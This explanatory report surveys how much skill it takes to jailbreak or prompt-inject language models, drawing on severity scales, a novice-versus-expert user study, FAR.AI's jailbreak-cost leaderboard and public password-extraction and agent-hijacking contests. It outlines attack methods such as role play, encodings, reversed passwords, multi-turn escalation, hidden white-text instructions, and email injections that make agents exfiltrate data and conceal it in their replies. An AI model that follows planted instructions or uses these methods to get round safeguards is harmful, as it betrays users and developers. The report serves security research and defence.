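# How much skill it takes to find vulnerabilities in large language models, and who finds them

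## What counts as a flaw in a language model, and what counts as skill

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue or answer what someone types into it. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. Developers try to prevent harmful output, such as working malware, by training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. These measures are commonly called safeguards. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a repeatable way to make a model, or a product built on it, do what its developer meant to prevent.

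People with very different backgrounds have found such flaws since the first public prompt injections of 2022. The expertise required matters because it affects how many people can find them. If it takes years of specialist training, few people can do it, and a developer can hire a fair share of them. A very large number of people can do it if all they need is skill with words and a free evening. This report covers flaws in language models, not the use of language models to find bugs in other software.

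### Why ordinary language is enough

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they work on. Where the separation fails, an attacker can enter a command where the program expects data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces many old security problems to this failure, including SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never reads the data as a command.

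Language models have no such cure. A chatbot's developer writes a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that comes before the conversation. The user's words follow, sometimes with text from a web page or an email. The model receives all of this as one run of text and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve it for interview, and the tool may do so because nothing in the model marks the CV as material to assess rather than instructions to follow. Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to give the system prompt priority or by wrapping outside text in labels. But the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions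 from other text, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

Developers train a model on requests it should decline, which gives it a tendency to decline similar requests, not a fixed list of forbidden ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two ways around this tendency in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. An attacker can put a request into a form that the safety training didn't cover but the model still understands, such as a rare language. Or the attacker can make the training to follow instructions conflict with the training to refuse, for example by asking for the answer in the voice of a character. A model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper primer of November 2026, notes that a prompt that fails once may work when the user repeats or alters it.

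A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested the company's Phi-3 models and found that the larger ones were generally better at following instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) points out that this may also make them easier to manipulate. Larger models can also read encoded text that smaller ones cannot, so an attacker can hide a request by encoding it.

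Anyone who can write can therefore at least try to find flaws. The NCSC suggested in an earlier post that testers of these systems may need techniques closer to social engineering (tricking people into doing things) than to classical hacking.

### The kinds of flaw

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse. For example, a user might jailbreak a model trained never to swear by asking it to write a scene in which a sailor stubs his toe and curses. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many harmful requests. How many is a matter of convention. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, set the threshold in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) at success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity.

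Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction against the wishes of the developer or the user. It is direct if the attacker is the user and types it in. Schneier on Security mentions someone who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into "selling" a car for $1. It is indirect if the attacker plants it in a page, email or file that the model reads later. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example, in which a web page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any LLM to reply only in emojis. A visitor who has a chatbot analyse the page gets emojis. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect attack.

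Some attacks extract information, such as the hidden instructions in a model's system prompt. When Microsoft released Bing Chat in 2023, a user got it to reveal that its internal name was Sydney and that it had been told not to disclose this. Such leaks often take little skill. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets. Whether a leak counts as a flaw depends on the developer. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them. A leak is more serious for a company that keeps a database password in its system prompt.

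Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Researchers have tested for it by planting canaries, which are made-up strings that are easy to recognise, in the training text and then extracting them from the trained model. The same method can extract a real person's phone number. Attackers can extract more when they already know more. Researchers needed only a single opening sentence to recover fragments of *New York Times* articles bit by bit.

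An application flaw lies in the software around the model, in its tools, permissions or code. For example, a website might insert a chatbot's answers into its pages without checking them. A visitor could then ask for an answer containing a formatting command that turns half the page bold. The fault is in the site's code, and a programmer can fix it there without changing the model.

Real attacks often combine several of these. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which the red team used injections in a little-used language to learn the names of a product's internal functions, then used a planted instruction to make the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to take private user data. The team wrote every prompt by hand, and it also needed a good idea of how the product's parts worked together.

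Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, treats it as one in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the two as separate steps of one attack, in which injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model and a jailbreak then frees the model from its constraints. Separating them is more useful for questions about skill, because getting a model to read a planted email and getting it past its refusals can require different abilities. A count of prompt injections under OWASP's definition includes every jailbreak, so it cannot be compared directly with a count that separates the two.

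### Finding, repeating and exploiting

Finding a flaw means discovering it, repeating it means reproducing what somebody else found, and exploiting it means using it to cause harm. Much of the disagreement over whether "anyone" can jailbreak a model comes from treating these acts as the same.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It roughly separates finding a jailbreak, putting it to use, and the hacking itself. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can get hold of a technique, and scores range from zero for one that takes months of specialist work to the maximum for one that is already public. "Ease of weaponization" covers the effort and the skill with LLMs that an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a running attack. "Capability gain" is about expertise in hacking itself, and how far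 the model's output takes someone beyond the tools already available. The draft slightly blurs the first two categories, because a clarifying sentence also puts the skill of finding a technique under ease of weaponization.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, followed with a similar scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a jailbreak scores zero for ease of deployment if knowledgeable people have to steer it, and three if a novice can use it with little effort.

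Almost all the difficulty can lie in one of the acts. A specialist may need days of computing to find a string of nonsense characters that anyone can then paste. In other cases, a simple role play gets a model to discuss a dangerous procedure, but the person asking cannot tell which parts of the answer are right. Anthropic rates the capability gain lower in such cases because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement that the output was supposed to replace. Kumari writes that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anybody has hacked a company or stolen its data.

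Repeating a published attack can also take some skill, because developers patch their models. When Rossi and colleagues tried published injections on ChatGPT and GPT-3 in 2023, some no longer worked and others worked only after further adjustment. A person who can make such adjustments has already done a little of the work of finding an attack.

### The parts of skill

"Expertise" covers several things that researchers can measure separately:

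- Knowledge of machine learning, meaning whether the attacker understands how models work inside and could train or alter one.
- Programming, from none at all to the ability to write a tool that sends thousands of prompts and sorts the replies.
- Security experience, which shows in years of testing software and in a habit of looking at a product as a chain of parts, any of which may give.
- Knowledge of the harmful subject, which a test can measure by asking someone to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.
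- Time, in hours or in number of attempts.
- Money, for accounts, computing and the model's own usage fees.
- Access to the target, since not every attacker can see or touch the same things.

NIST's taxonomy defines fairly exact levels of access. Most people have query access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs as black-box attackers. Some services also return the probabilities behind each word, which helps an attacker who knows how to use them. Resource control means being able to change a document or page that the model will read. Model control means being able to change the model itself, either because its weights (the numbers that make it up) are public or because the developer sells a retraining service. An attacker with model control can train the refusals away. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights.

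Measuring difficulty in money has the advantage of giving one figure per model. FAR.AI ran an automated search for a universal jailbreak, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and calculated what the search cost. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* puts the cost at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the search had found nothing after more than $14,200. The difficulty of jailbreaking an LLM therefore varies widely, even among leading models in the same month. These figures presumably leave out the labour of the specialists who collected the techniques and built the tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account of the test, reports, though, that the building blocks of some successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could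 find them in about fifteen minutes.

Expertise and the number of attempts can also substitute for each other. On Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's 1,000 randomly assembled attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks without human guidance, while 500 attacks composed with expert guidance yielded 385. An attacker without the expertise could still find universal jailbreaks by paying for more attempts. Neither expertise nor more attempts were enough on the two strongest models, at least with these techniques.

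The list leaves out the talent for persuasion that the NCSC post hints at, because nobody has a good measure for it. No degree or job title certifies this talent, so a study that sorts participants by their training in computer science will count someone who is gifted at persuasion but lacks that training as a novice, and may then report that novices do well.

### Families of method

The table lists the main types of attack method, from least to most skill needed to devise an attack from scratch. Repeating an existing attack of any type takes much less skill than devising it.

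| Method family | How it works | What the attacker needs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests and role play | The attacker asks outright, or asks the model to answer as a character free of the usual rules | Fluent writing and some minutes; no programming | An ordinary account |
| Encodings and translation | The attacker writes the request in a code, an odd spelling or a less common language that safety training covered thinly | Awareness that such gaps exist; a free converter or a second language | An ordinary account |
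| Patient multi-turn conversation | The attacker opens with innocent questions and moves towards the goal in small steps | Persistence, close reading of replies, enough subject knowledge to pick the next question | An ordinary account |
| Indirect injection into a product with tools | The attacker plants text where the product will read it, so as to set off one of its tools | Security experience, often some programming, an understanding of what the product reads and may do | A place to plant the text; ideally a copy of the product to practise on |
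| White-box optimisation | A program uses the model's internal numbers to search for a string that makes compliance likely | Machine learning, programming and substantial computing | The weights of the target, or of an open model that resembles it |

The ranking is rough, especially for indirect injection. That row includes both hiding a line of white text in a CV, which takes only a word processor, and the three-stage Microsoft operation, which took professionals. Multi-turn attacks take less skill than they did when they were invented. Microsoft's Crescendo technique, which Kumari says could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, began as a manual method, but NIST records that researchers later had a second LLM run the whole conversation. White-box optimisation requires access to a model's internals, but the strings it finds on an open model sometimes work on a closed one.

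More skill does not bring proportionally more success. After more than 80 operations on over 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that basic techniques often work as well as methods that compute on the model's internals, and sometimes better. Those methods are expensive and need access that most commercial systems do not give. Hand-written jailbreaks also circulate on forums far more widely than the strings these methods produce. The conclusion is one experienced team's judgement, supported by case studies rather than a head-to-head trial. Using a basic technique can also take skill, since a professional has usually picked it from a long list with a fair idea of where it will work.

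### A chatbot with a password

One public contest asked 34,555 players to make a chatbot reveal a password in its system prompt that it was supposed to keep secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same task to an attacking program built on an LLM. Their chatbot held three secrets. The program sent ten attempts per round, kept the five most successful and rewrote them for the next round. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. Each campaign continued until a single reply gave away all the secrets, or nearly everything, or until 500 rounds had passed.

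With no protection the chatbot gave up its whole system prompt almost at once. The attacker needs nothing here but the idea of asking.

Now the developer adds a rule to the system prompt that the model must never reveal the password. Blunt demands start to fail, so the attacker has to think of an innocent-looking task that uses the password. This takes verbal ingenuity but no technical knowledge. The rule lasted 49 rounds, or about 490 attempts. A filter that checked incoming messages against a list of suspicious phrases and used a second model to look for attacks lasted 39 rounds. Such a filter always misses some wordings, and the attacker has to find them by noticing which ones it blocks.

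Labels that marked the user's text as data held until round 84. A formal ranking of the system prompt above the user lasted 247 rounds, and repeating the security rules at the beginning and end of the prompt lasted 277. Breaking these defences took more patience but hardly a different kind of skill. A program can make the roughly 2,770 attempts in 277 rounds in an afternoon, but a person typing them would need far longer. The campaigns also failed for a long time before succeeding suddenly in a single round, so a tester who gives up after fifty tries learns little about what the thousandth would do. Each defence has only one recorded breaking point, so small differences, such as 39 rounds against 49, probably mean nothing.

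The next defence is a filter in ordinary code that checks each reply and blocks it if it contains any part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues recorded no leak across 15,000 attacks on the two set-ups with this filter, but they counted a leak only when the secret, the chatbot's name or a run of words from the prompt appeared verbatim, which is what the filter blocks. A reply that spelled the password backwards would have passed the filter and would not have been counted as a leak. To get past a filter like this, a human attacker needs some knowledge of encodings and the ability to guess at a filter that nobody has described (the second row of the table).

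Several of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is stronger than its data support. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks produced 23 small leaks and no complete secret. The comparison of models is also hard to interpret, because each model attacked itself. With no added defence and default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 to reach its worst leak. That difference may be due as much to weaker attacks as to stronger defence.

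The last step is to take the password out of the prompt and have separate code check what the user enters. No conversation can then extract the password, because the model does not have it. David C recommends the equivalent for tools, which is to give a model reading a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has. An attacker who still wants the password has to find an application flaw in the login code or the server behind it, and programming skills and security experience are useful for that.

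## Experiments that compare novices with experts

The simplest way to find out how much expertise matters is to give novices and experts the same task and compare their results. Researchers have rarely done this with jailbreaks. The main exception is a user study in *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which people often take as evidence that anyone can jailbreak a model.

### Ninety-two people and one request

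The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who answered 1 to 5 counted as novices, and the 46 who answered 6 to 10 counted as experts. Half of the novices and half of the experts could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the rest had to work without any LLM, which made four groups of 23.

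Every participant tried to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time, and each received a $15 gift card at the end. They had to start a new conversation for each query, so nobody could work toward a jailbreak gradually over many turns.

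Human annotators scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. A score of 1 meant that the model hadn't refused but had given almost nothing useful. The researchers looked at each participant's best score and total score.

Experts did better on both measures. They were more likely to reach a best score of 2 or 3, while some novices never got past 0 because GPT-3.5 refused everything they tried. Of the 46 novices, 39 tried the request without disguising it, compared with 11 of the experts, and it failed every time. Then 21 of the novices made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and that failed too. Yu and colleagues think the experts knew ChatGPT's restrictions too well to bother with the undisguised request.

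Most of the experts imitated or adapted jailbreaks that were already circulating, often with the same keywords and the same names for imaginary AI characters, so part of their lead over the novices may reflect how much they had read. The novices presumably knew fewer jailbreaks and had to think up their own ways to disguise a request, which were more varied. Some of them presented the request as a way of protecting someone, for example by claiming to need samples of fake news in order to recognise it. This approach was missing from the researchers' catalogue of 448 jailbreaks from forums and websites, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

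People can also have a workable idea and fail to make it work. In a survey after the experiment, one respondent suggested moving step by step from a harmless request to the harmful one. The researchers tried this briefly and gave up when the model began refusing halfway. Microsoft's Crescendo technique uses the same idea successfully.

### Whether expertise made a difference

Yu and colleagues write in the paper's summary that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". People at both levels of expertise did often succeed, but the results don't support reading the phrase to mean that expertise made no difference. When discussing the study's limits, Yu and colleagues write that the two groups differed clearly in approach and success rate.

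Later papers tend to cite the study for what novices can do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, cite it for the claim that people with a limited technical background can learn to write effective jailbreaks. This is a fairly careful reading, but the study didn't measure technical background. Participants were asked how much they knew about jailbreaking. A professional programmer who had never tried to jailbreak a model would have counted as a novice, so the results don't show whether people without technical training do as well as engineers.

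The researchers also didn't test whether the gap between novices and experts could be due to chance. Their only significance test of the participants' scores compared the best scores of people who had help from ChatGPT with those of people who didn't, and it found no significant difference (p = 0.1159, against a threshold of 0.1). The printed test statistic of −1.4373 doesn't match that p-value, since with 92 people it should give about 0.15, but the difference is not significant with either p-value.

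AI help may still have been useful. The test statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the groups, and a study with 46 people in each group would miss a real difference of that size more than half the time. The help was also rather poor. Nine of the 46 people who had it asked ChatGPT outright for a prompt that would produce the fake story, and it refused. It was more useful to people who asked for one part of a prompt, such as an excuse or a fictional setting, or who had it rephrase a prompt to sound innocent. Yu and colleagues say that working with the AI tended to take more knowledge of the subject than working alone.

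An attacker in 2026 can find an assistant that is less likely to refuse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used a jailbroken copy of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for their tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. It would be useful to know whether such an assistant helps novices more than experts. Comparing the four groups in the 2024 study could have given a first answer for ChatGPT, but the paper doesn't report a test of this question.

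The experts' lead in the 2024 study is probably real, since it appears in both measures and fits with how novices spent their first attempts, but its size is unclear. Neither measure adjusts for the number of attempts, so someone who enjoyed the task and stayed for an hour would tend to score higher than someone equally able who left after ten minutes. People who rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly may well stay longer.

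### How far the result carries

Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, so most of the "experts" must have given themselves a 6 or a 7. They were probably keen amateurs, and professional red-teamers might have been much further ahead of the novices. People also judge their own ability badly, and putting capable people among the novices or weak ones among the experts makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that later studies measure expertise objectively.

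The sample was also young, with 59 of the 92 participants between 18 and 25 and none over 45. All of them had used ChatGPT before. For these reasons, the novices' success may not hold for the general public.

The request in the user study was easy to get past a model's refusals. The researchers also tested the jailbreaks they had collected on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, using six kinds of harmful request. Requests for misinformation succeeded most often, in 31% to 40% of attempts depending on the type of jailbreak, compared with 4% to 16% for explicit content. The jailbreaks worked less often on GPT-4 than on the other two models. Some novices in the user study thus failed even with the easiest kind of request and one of the weaker models.

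Anyone can also judge whether a fake news story is believable, so the study didn't test knowledge of a harmful subject.

Timm and colleagues tested the novices' usual opening move, asking outright, on four models from 2026, all much newer than GPT-3.5. They sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times without any jailbreak, to imitate someone who just keeps asking, and counted a request as successful if at least one reply gave real help. No requests succeeded on Claude Fable 5, one succeeded on each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15 succeeded on Grok 4.5. Asking outright is therefore still a poor method, even on Grok 4.5.

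All 17 of these successes came from the half of the requests that experts had reviewed, which were technically specific and didn't mention any harmful purpose. The other half made the purpose plain. The numbers are small and the two halves differ in other ways, but the results suggest that someone who knows a subject well enough to ask a precise question will occasionally get an answer without a jailbreak.

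### A program takes over the failed attempts

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a program built from LLMs could fix 766 prompts that had failed in the user study. One model rewrote the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered it, and another model rated the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 to guide the next rewrite. The program could repeat this for up to 100 rounds per prompt, and it turned 729 of the failures (95%) into successes. The 37 that still failed were only a sentence or two long and came from the stage when participants were asking more or less directly.

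Many people who failed may therefore have been fairly close to success, at least on this model. They had written something the program could build on, but lacked either the patience to keep revising it or a sense of what to revise.

The program had both persistence and a good deal of expertise, which the researchers had built into it. They had removed the components of one very effective public jailbreak one at a time and measured how much worse it became. Removing the passages that forbade the model to refuse, for example, cut its success rate by almost half. The researchers used this analysis and the user study to give the program three ways of rewriting a prompt: adding emphasis on not refusing, obscuring the sensitive parts and demanding more detail. A novice could use the finished program without any of this knowledge, but the researchers needed it to build the program.

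The paper reports no comparison with a simpler program that only resubmits the same prompt or rewords it at random. This makes it hard to say how much of the 95% came from the researchers' analysis and how much from having 100 tries.

### One expert against random choice

The FAR.AI report does include such a comparison, on much newer models. It compares 1,000 attacks that a program picked at random with 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand. Both sets were built from FAR.AI's kit of mostly public techniques, which allows more than 100 million valid combinations. Each attack uses one of 23 core strategies to carry the harmful request, and can add extras such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question. Both sets had to use the 23 strategies about equally often, so the expert couldn't pick the best one and refine it. The expert also didn't tailor the attacks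 to any model or subject. The experiment therefore measured a narrow skill, knowing which extras tend to work with a given strategy.

The researchers used 72 requests in each of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) and applied FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak to each area separately.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
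|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per attack tried, the expert found about 12 times as many jailbreaks as random selection did on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's jailbreaks were also broader, with many more of them working in three or more areas, while most of the random ones worked in only one. Expert choice also raised the average success rate on single requests, on every model according to the report's main text but only on the two weak ones according to a chart caption. Any gain on the two strong models was too small to produce a universal jailbreak.

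Timm and colleagues then asked whether the expert had found different weaknesses or the same ones more efficiently. They ranked the ten combinations of the two weak models and five areas by how well the random attacks did, and again by how well the expert's did. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Where random attacks did relatively well, the expert's did even better. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against weak points that random search already exposes.

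The expert did better mostly by avoiding techniques that made no difference or lowered the chance of success. Random attacks included many of these, while the expert relied on a small set with a good record. Similarly, Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory task on ordinary hacking in which people with more hacking experience worked more efficiently. Much of the expert's knowledge would fit into a short list, so it is easy to pass on. The public version of the FAR.AI report identifies the best and worst techniques only by number. If somebody published their names, a novice could probably close much of the expert's lead on the weaker models.

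Without such a list, the random program needed about 16 attacks for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5, and about 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program can easily run that many, but a person would have to write and test every attack by hand, and most would give up much earlier.

The high correlation is less surprising given that both sets of attacks came from the same kit and used the same core strategies in equal proportions. The expert therefore had little chance to reveal a new kind of weakness. The experiment left out inventing new techniques, which may be the most valuable thing an expert can do. It also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

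The biology results suggest that a determined developer can defend against this sort of expertise. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on the newer Grok 4.5. The random attacks also produced none on Grok 4.5. A separate filter probably accounts for at least some of the change, because Grok 4.5's service blocked more than 80% of undisguised biology requests before the model could answer.

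The random program is not a good stand-in for a human novice either. It started with the specialists' kit, which a real novice doesn't have, but it couldn't read a refusal and guess what caused it, as a novice can. There was also only one expert, so we don't know whether another would have done better or worse.

### Novices and experts on newer models

No published experiment appears to have compared human novices with human experts at jailbreaking a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems, some relevant to weapons, to people with little biological training. One group had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the other had only the internet. Of the people with LLMs, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

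This is limited evidence that novices can jailbreak recent models. The figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and someone who never met a refusal would also have given no indication of difficulty. Answering a hard exam question about viruses may not require a jailbreak. The participants were also novices only in biology. Some had experience writing prompts and evaluating models, and the paper says they included expert red-teamers. The biology experts in the study worked without LLMs, so their results don't show whether they would have got past the safeguards more easily.

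Other recent tests used only expert attackers, so their results can't be used to measure how much experience helps. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours on the task at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (13%) worked on at least one model. In *CommandSans* (2025), expert attackers who could read an email assistant's source code succeeded in 34% of attempts when it had no defence and in under 3% when it had one. The gap between novices and experts might have been quite different with the defence than without it, but no novices took part.

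Novices are probably missing in part because developers can often do without them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a test in which a red team plays the part of novice attackers. Its members get at least as much access and information as a novice would have, and they can look for the easiest requests in the set. If skilled people fail under these conditions, novices should fail too. This is a sensible way to show that a model is safe enough, but if the red team succeeds, the developer still doesn't know how many less skilled people could have done the same.

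Researchers who recruited proper novices and experts would also have to decide what kind of expertise to compare, because people who know a subject well aren't necessarily good at attacks. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) compares how teachers tested chatbots they had built with how people later used them. The teachers' tests covered 91% of the ways people used the chatbots as intended, but only 26% of the ways people tried to misuse them, for instance to get answers or have their work written for them. When users did get a chatbot to give them answers, in 92% of cases the teachers had already written instructions forbidding this but hadn't tried to break them. Professional knowledge doesn't seem to help people notice attacks either. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), professionals were worse than general users at telling when an AI agent was deceiving them.

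## What large public contests show about ordinary participants

The experiment that compared novices with experts had 92 participants. Public contests draw thousands and let them attack for as long as they like. But the organisers usually know little about the players, so a contest is better evidence of how hard a target is to break than of what skills it takes to break it.

### A password game with ten levels

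The password contest mentioned earlier ran from June to September 2023. Immersive Labs, a British company that sells cybersecurity training, built the chatbot on ChatGPT. Blythe, Breen and Iqbal (2025) count 34,555 participants and 316,637 submissions in the company's own report, *Unveiling the Dark Side of GenAI*.

Level 1 had no defence. At level 2, the chatbot was told not to reveal the password. Level 3 introduced a fuller system prompt, with instructions such as to deny knowing the password or to refuse to translate it. At level 4, Immersive Labs added checks in ordinary code, which could block a reply before the player saw it. The remaining levels combined a custom prompt with one or more of these checks, so players had to persuade the chatbot to reveal information about the password in a form that the checks missed.

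There were five checks. The simplest searched the reply for the password. Another searched both the player's message and the reply for suspicious words, such as the name of a common encoding. Two more looked for the password in encoded form or with its letters separated by commas, spaces or line breaks. The last had the model try to guess the password from the reply, and blocked the reply if the guess was correct.

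Players changed their methods as the defences changed. At level 1 they mostly asked for the password outright. At levels 2 and 3 they asked questions about it or requested a story or poem that used it. At levels 4 and 5, just after the code checks came in, the most common technique was to ask for the password backwards. At level 6, encodings were the most common. Role play, perhaps the most famous kind of jailbreak, came only tenth among the 12 techniques the researchers ranked by frequency. The ranking doesn't measure how well each technique worked.

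None of the common techniques requires programming or much charm. At every level, around nine in ten prompts were emotionally neutral, and players rarely flattered or threatened the chatbot.

### How many players finished

Immersive Labs (2024) announced in a press release that 88% of participants tricked the chatbot on at least one level. Level 1 had no defence, so a player could be counted in the 88% after asking for the password once. The other 12% either failed to get the password or left before making a serious attempt.

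The release also states that 17% succeeded "across all levels". Blythe and colleagues, however, count 568 people who completed the challenge. The two figures are far apart:

- 17% of 34,555 participants is about 5,874 people.
- 568 out of 34,555 is 1.6%.

Neither document explains the tenfold difference, and the release gives a third version, that all 34,555 participants completed the entire challenge. The April 2025 edition of the report gives neither the 88% nor the 17%. eSecurity Planet's *Immersive Labs Study Reveals AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability in Bots* words the claim slightly differently, saying that 17% still tricked the chatbot "by level 10". Perhaps 17% was the success rate among people who reached the last level. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the figures, since about 3,340 people would have reached that level and 568 beaten it. A misplaced decimal point is less likely,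 because 568 finishers would round to 1.6%, not 1.7%.

The number of submissions also makes 17% hard to believe as a share of all players. If 5,874 people had finished, the other 28,681 must have sent at least one submission each, which leaves at most 287,956 for the finishers, or 49 each. Finishers would then have averaged fewer than five attempts per level, including the hardest levels, even if everybody else gave up after a single message. A count of 568 finishers doesn't raise this problem, so 1.6% is the safer figure, although the non-finishers include both people who lost interest and people who tried hard and failed.

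Immersive Labs concluded that people outside cybersecurity can trick chatbots too. Kev Breen, who co-wrote the report, told eSecurity Planet that users from non-technical backgrounds were "just as capable" as technical ones. The players included both security staff and teenagers, but the company published no results by occupation or age. It also sells training to employers worried about this risk. The conclusion may well be true of the early levels, but there is no evidence either way for level 10 because nobody has identified the 568 players.

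### Contests with prizes and harder targets

HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, attracted more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes ten challenges in which a model was given an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence. Contestants had to make the model print a fixed phrase saying it had been hacked, or reveal a hidden key. Shorter attacks earned more points, as did attacks on ChatGPT, which the organisers had found harder to beat than the other two models.

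Tensor Trust is an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a model and tries to get the models guarding other accounts to grant access. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues released the first 126,808 attacks along with 46,457 defences in *Tensor Trust* (2023). Chen and colleagues later analysed the full record up to February 2024, in which 3,244 players had attacked another player's account.

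*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by Microsoft researchers and others with a more realistic target, a simulated email assistant. Contestants tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a message to an outside address. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past any defences and trigger the sending tool with exactly the right contents. At the hardest of four levels, it also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it.

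Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, went further and tested AI agents, which can take actions through software tools. In its 2025 contest, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, contestants tried to make agents break their own rules. In one scenario, they had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information showing that its user was 14. The next contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used only indirect prompt injection. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

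| Contest | Participants | Attempts (average per person) | Recorded success | Target | Prizes | What the organisers recorded about backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersive Labs, 2023 | 34,555 | 316,637 (9) | 88% of people beat one level; 1.6% or 17% beat all ten | Chatbot built on ChatGPT | None reported | Mixed ages and industries, not tied to results |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | About 602,000 (up to 215) | 7.7% of practice prompts; 83.2% of prompts entered for scoring | GPT-3, ChatGPT and Flan-T5-XXL | $37,500 | Winners' universities |
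| Tensor Trust, 2023–24 | 3,244 attackers | 415,644 (128) | 7.9% of attempts | Mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo, with players' own defences | Game money | None; the public data are anonymous |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 | 461,640 (550) | About 3,000 of 208,095 distinct prompts (1.4%) | Email assistant on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, with various defences | Cash, by order of solving and difficulty | Affiliations of winners who became co-authors |
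| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million (about 900) | Over 62,000 attempts (3.4%) | Agents on 22 models | $171,800 | None reported |
| Gray Swan, 2025–26 | 464 | 271,588 (585) | 8,648 attempts (3.2%) | Agents on 13 models | $40,000 | Mixed experience, not measured |

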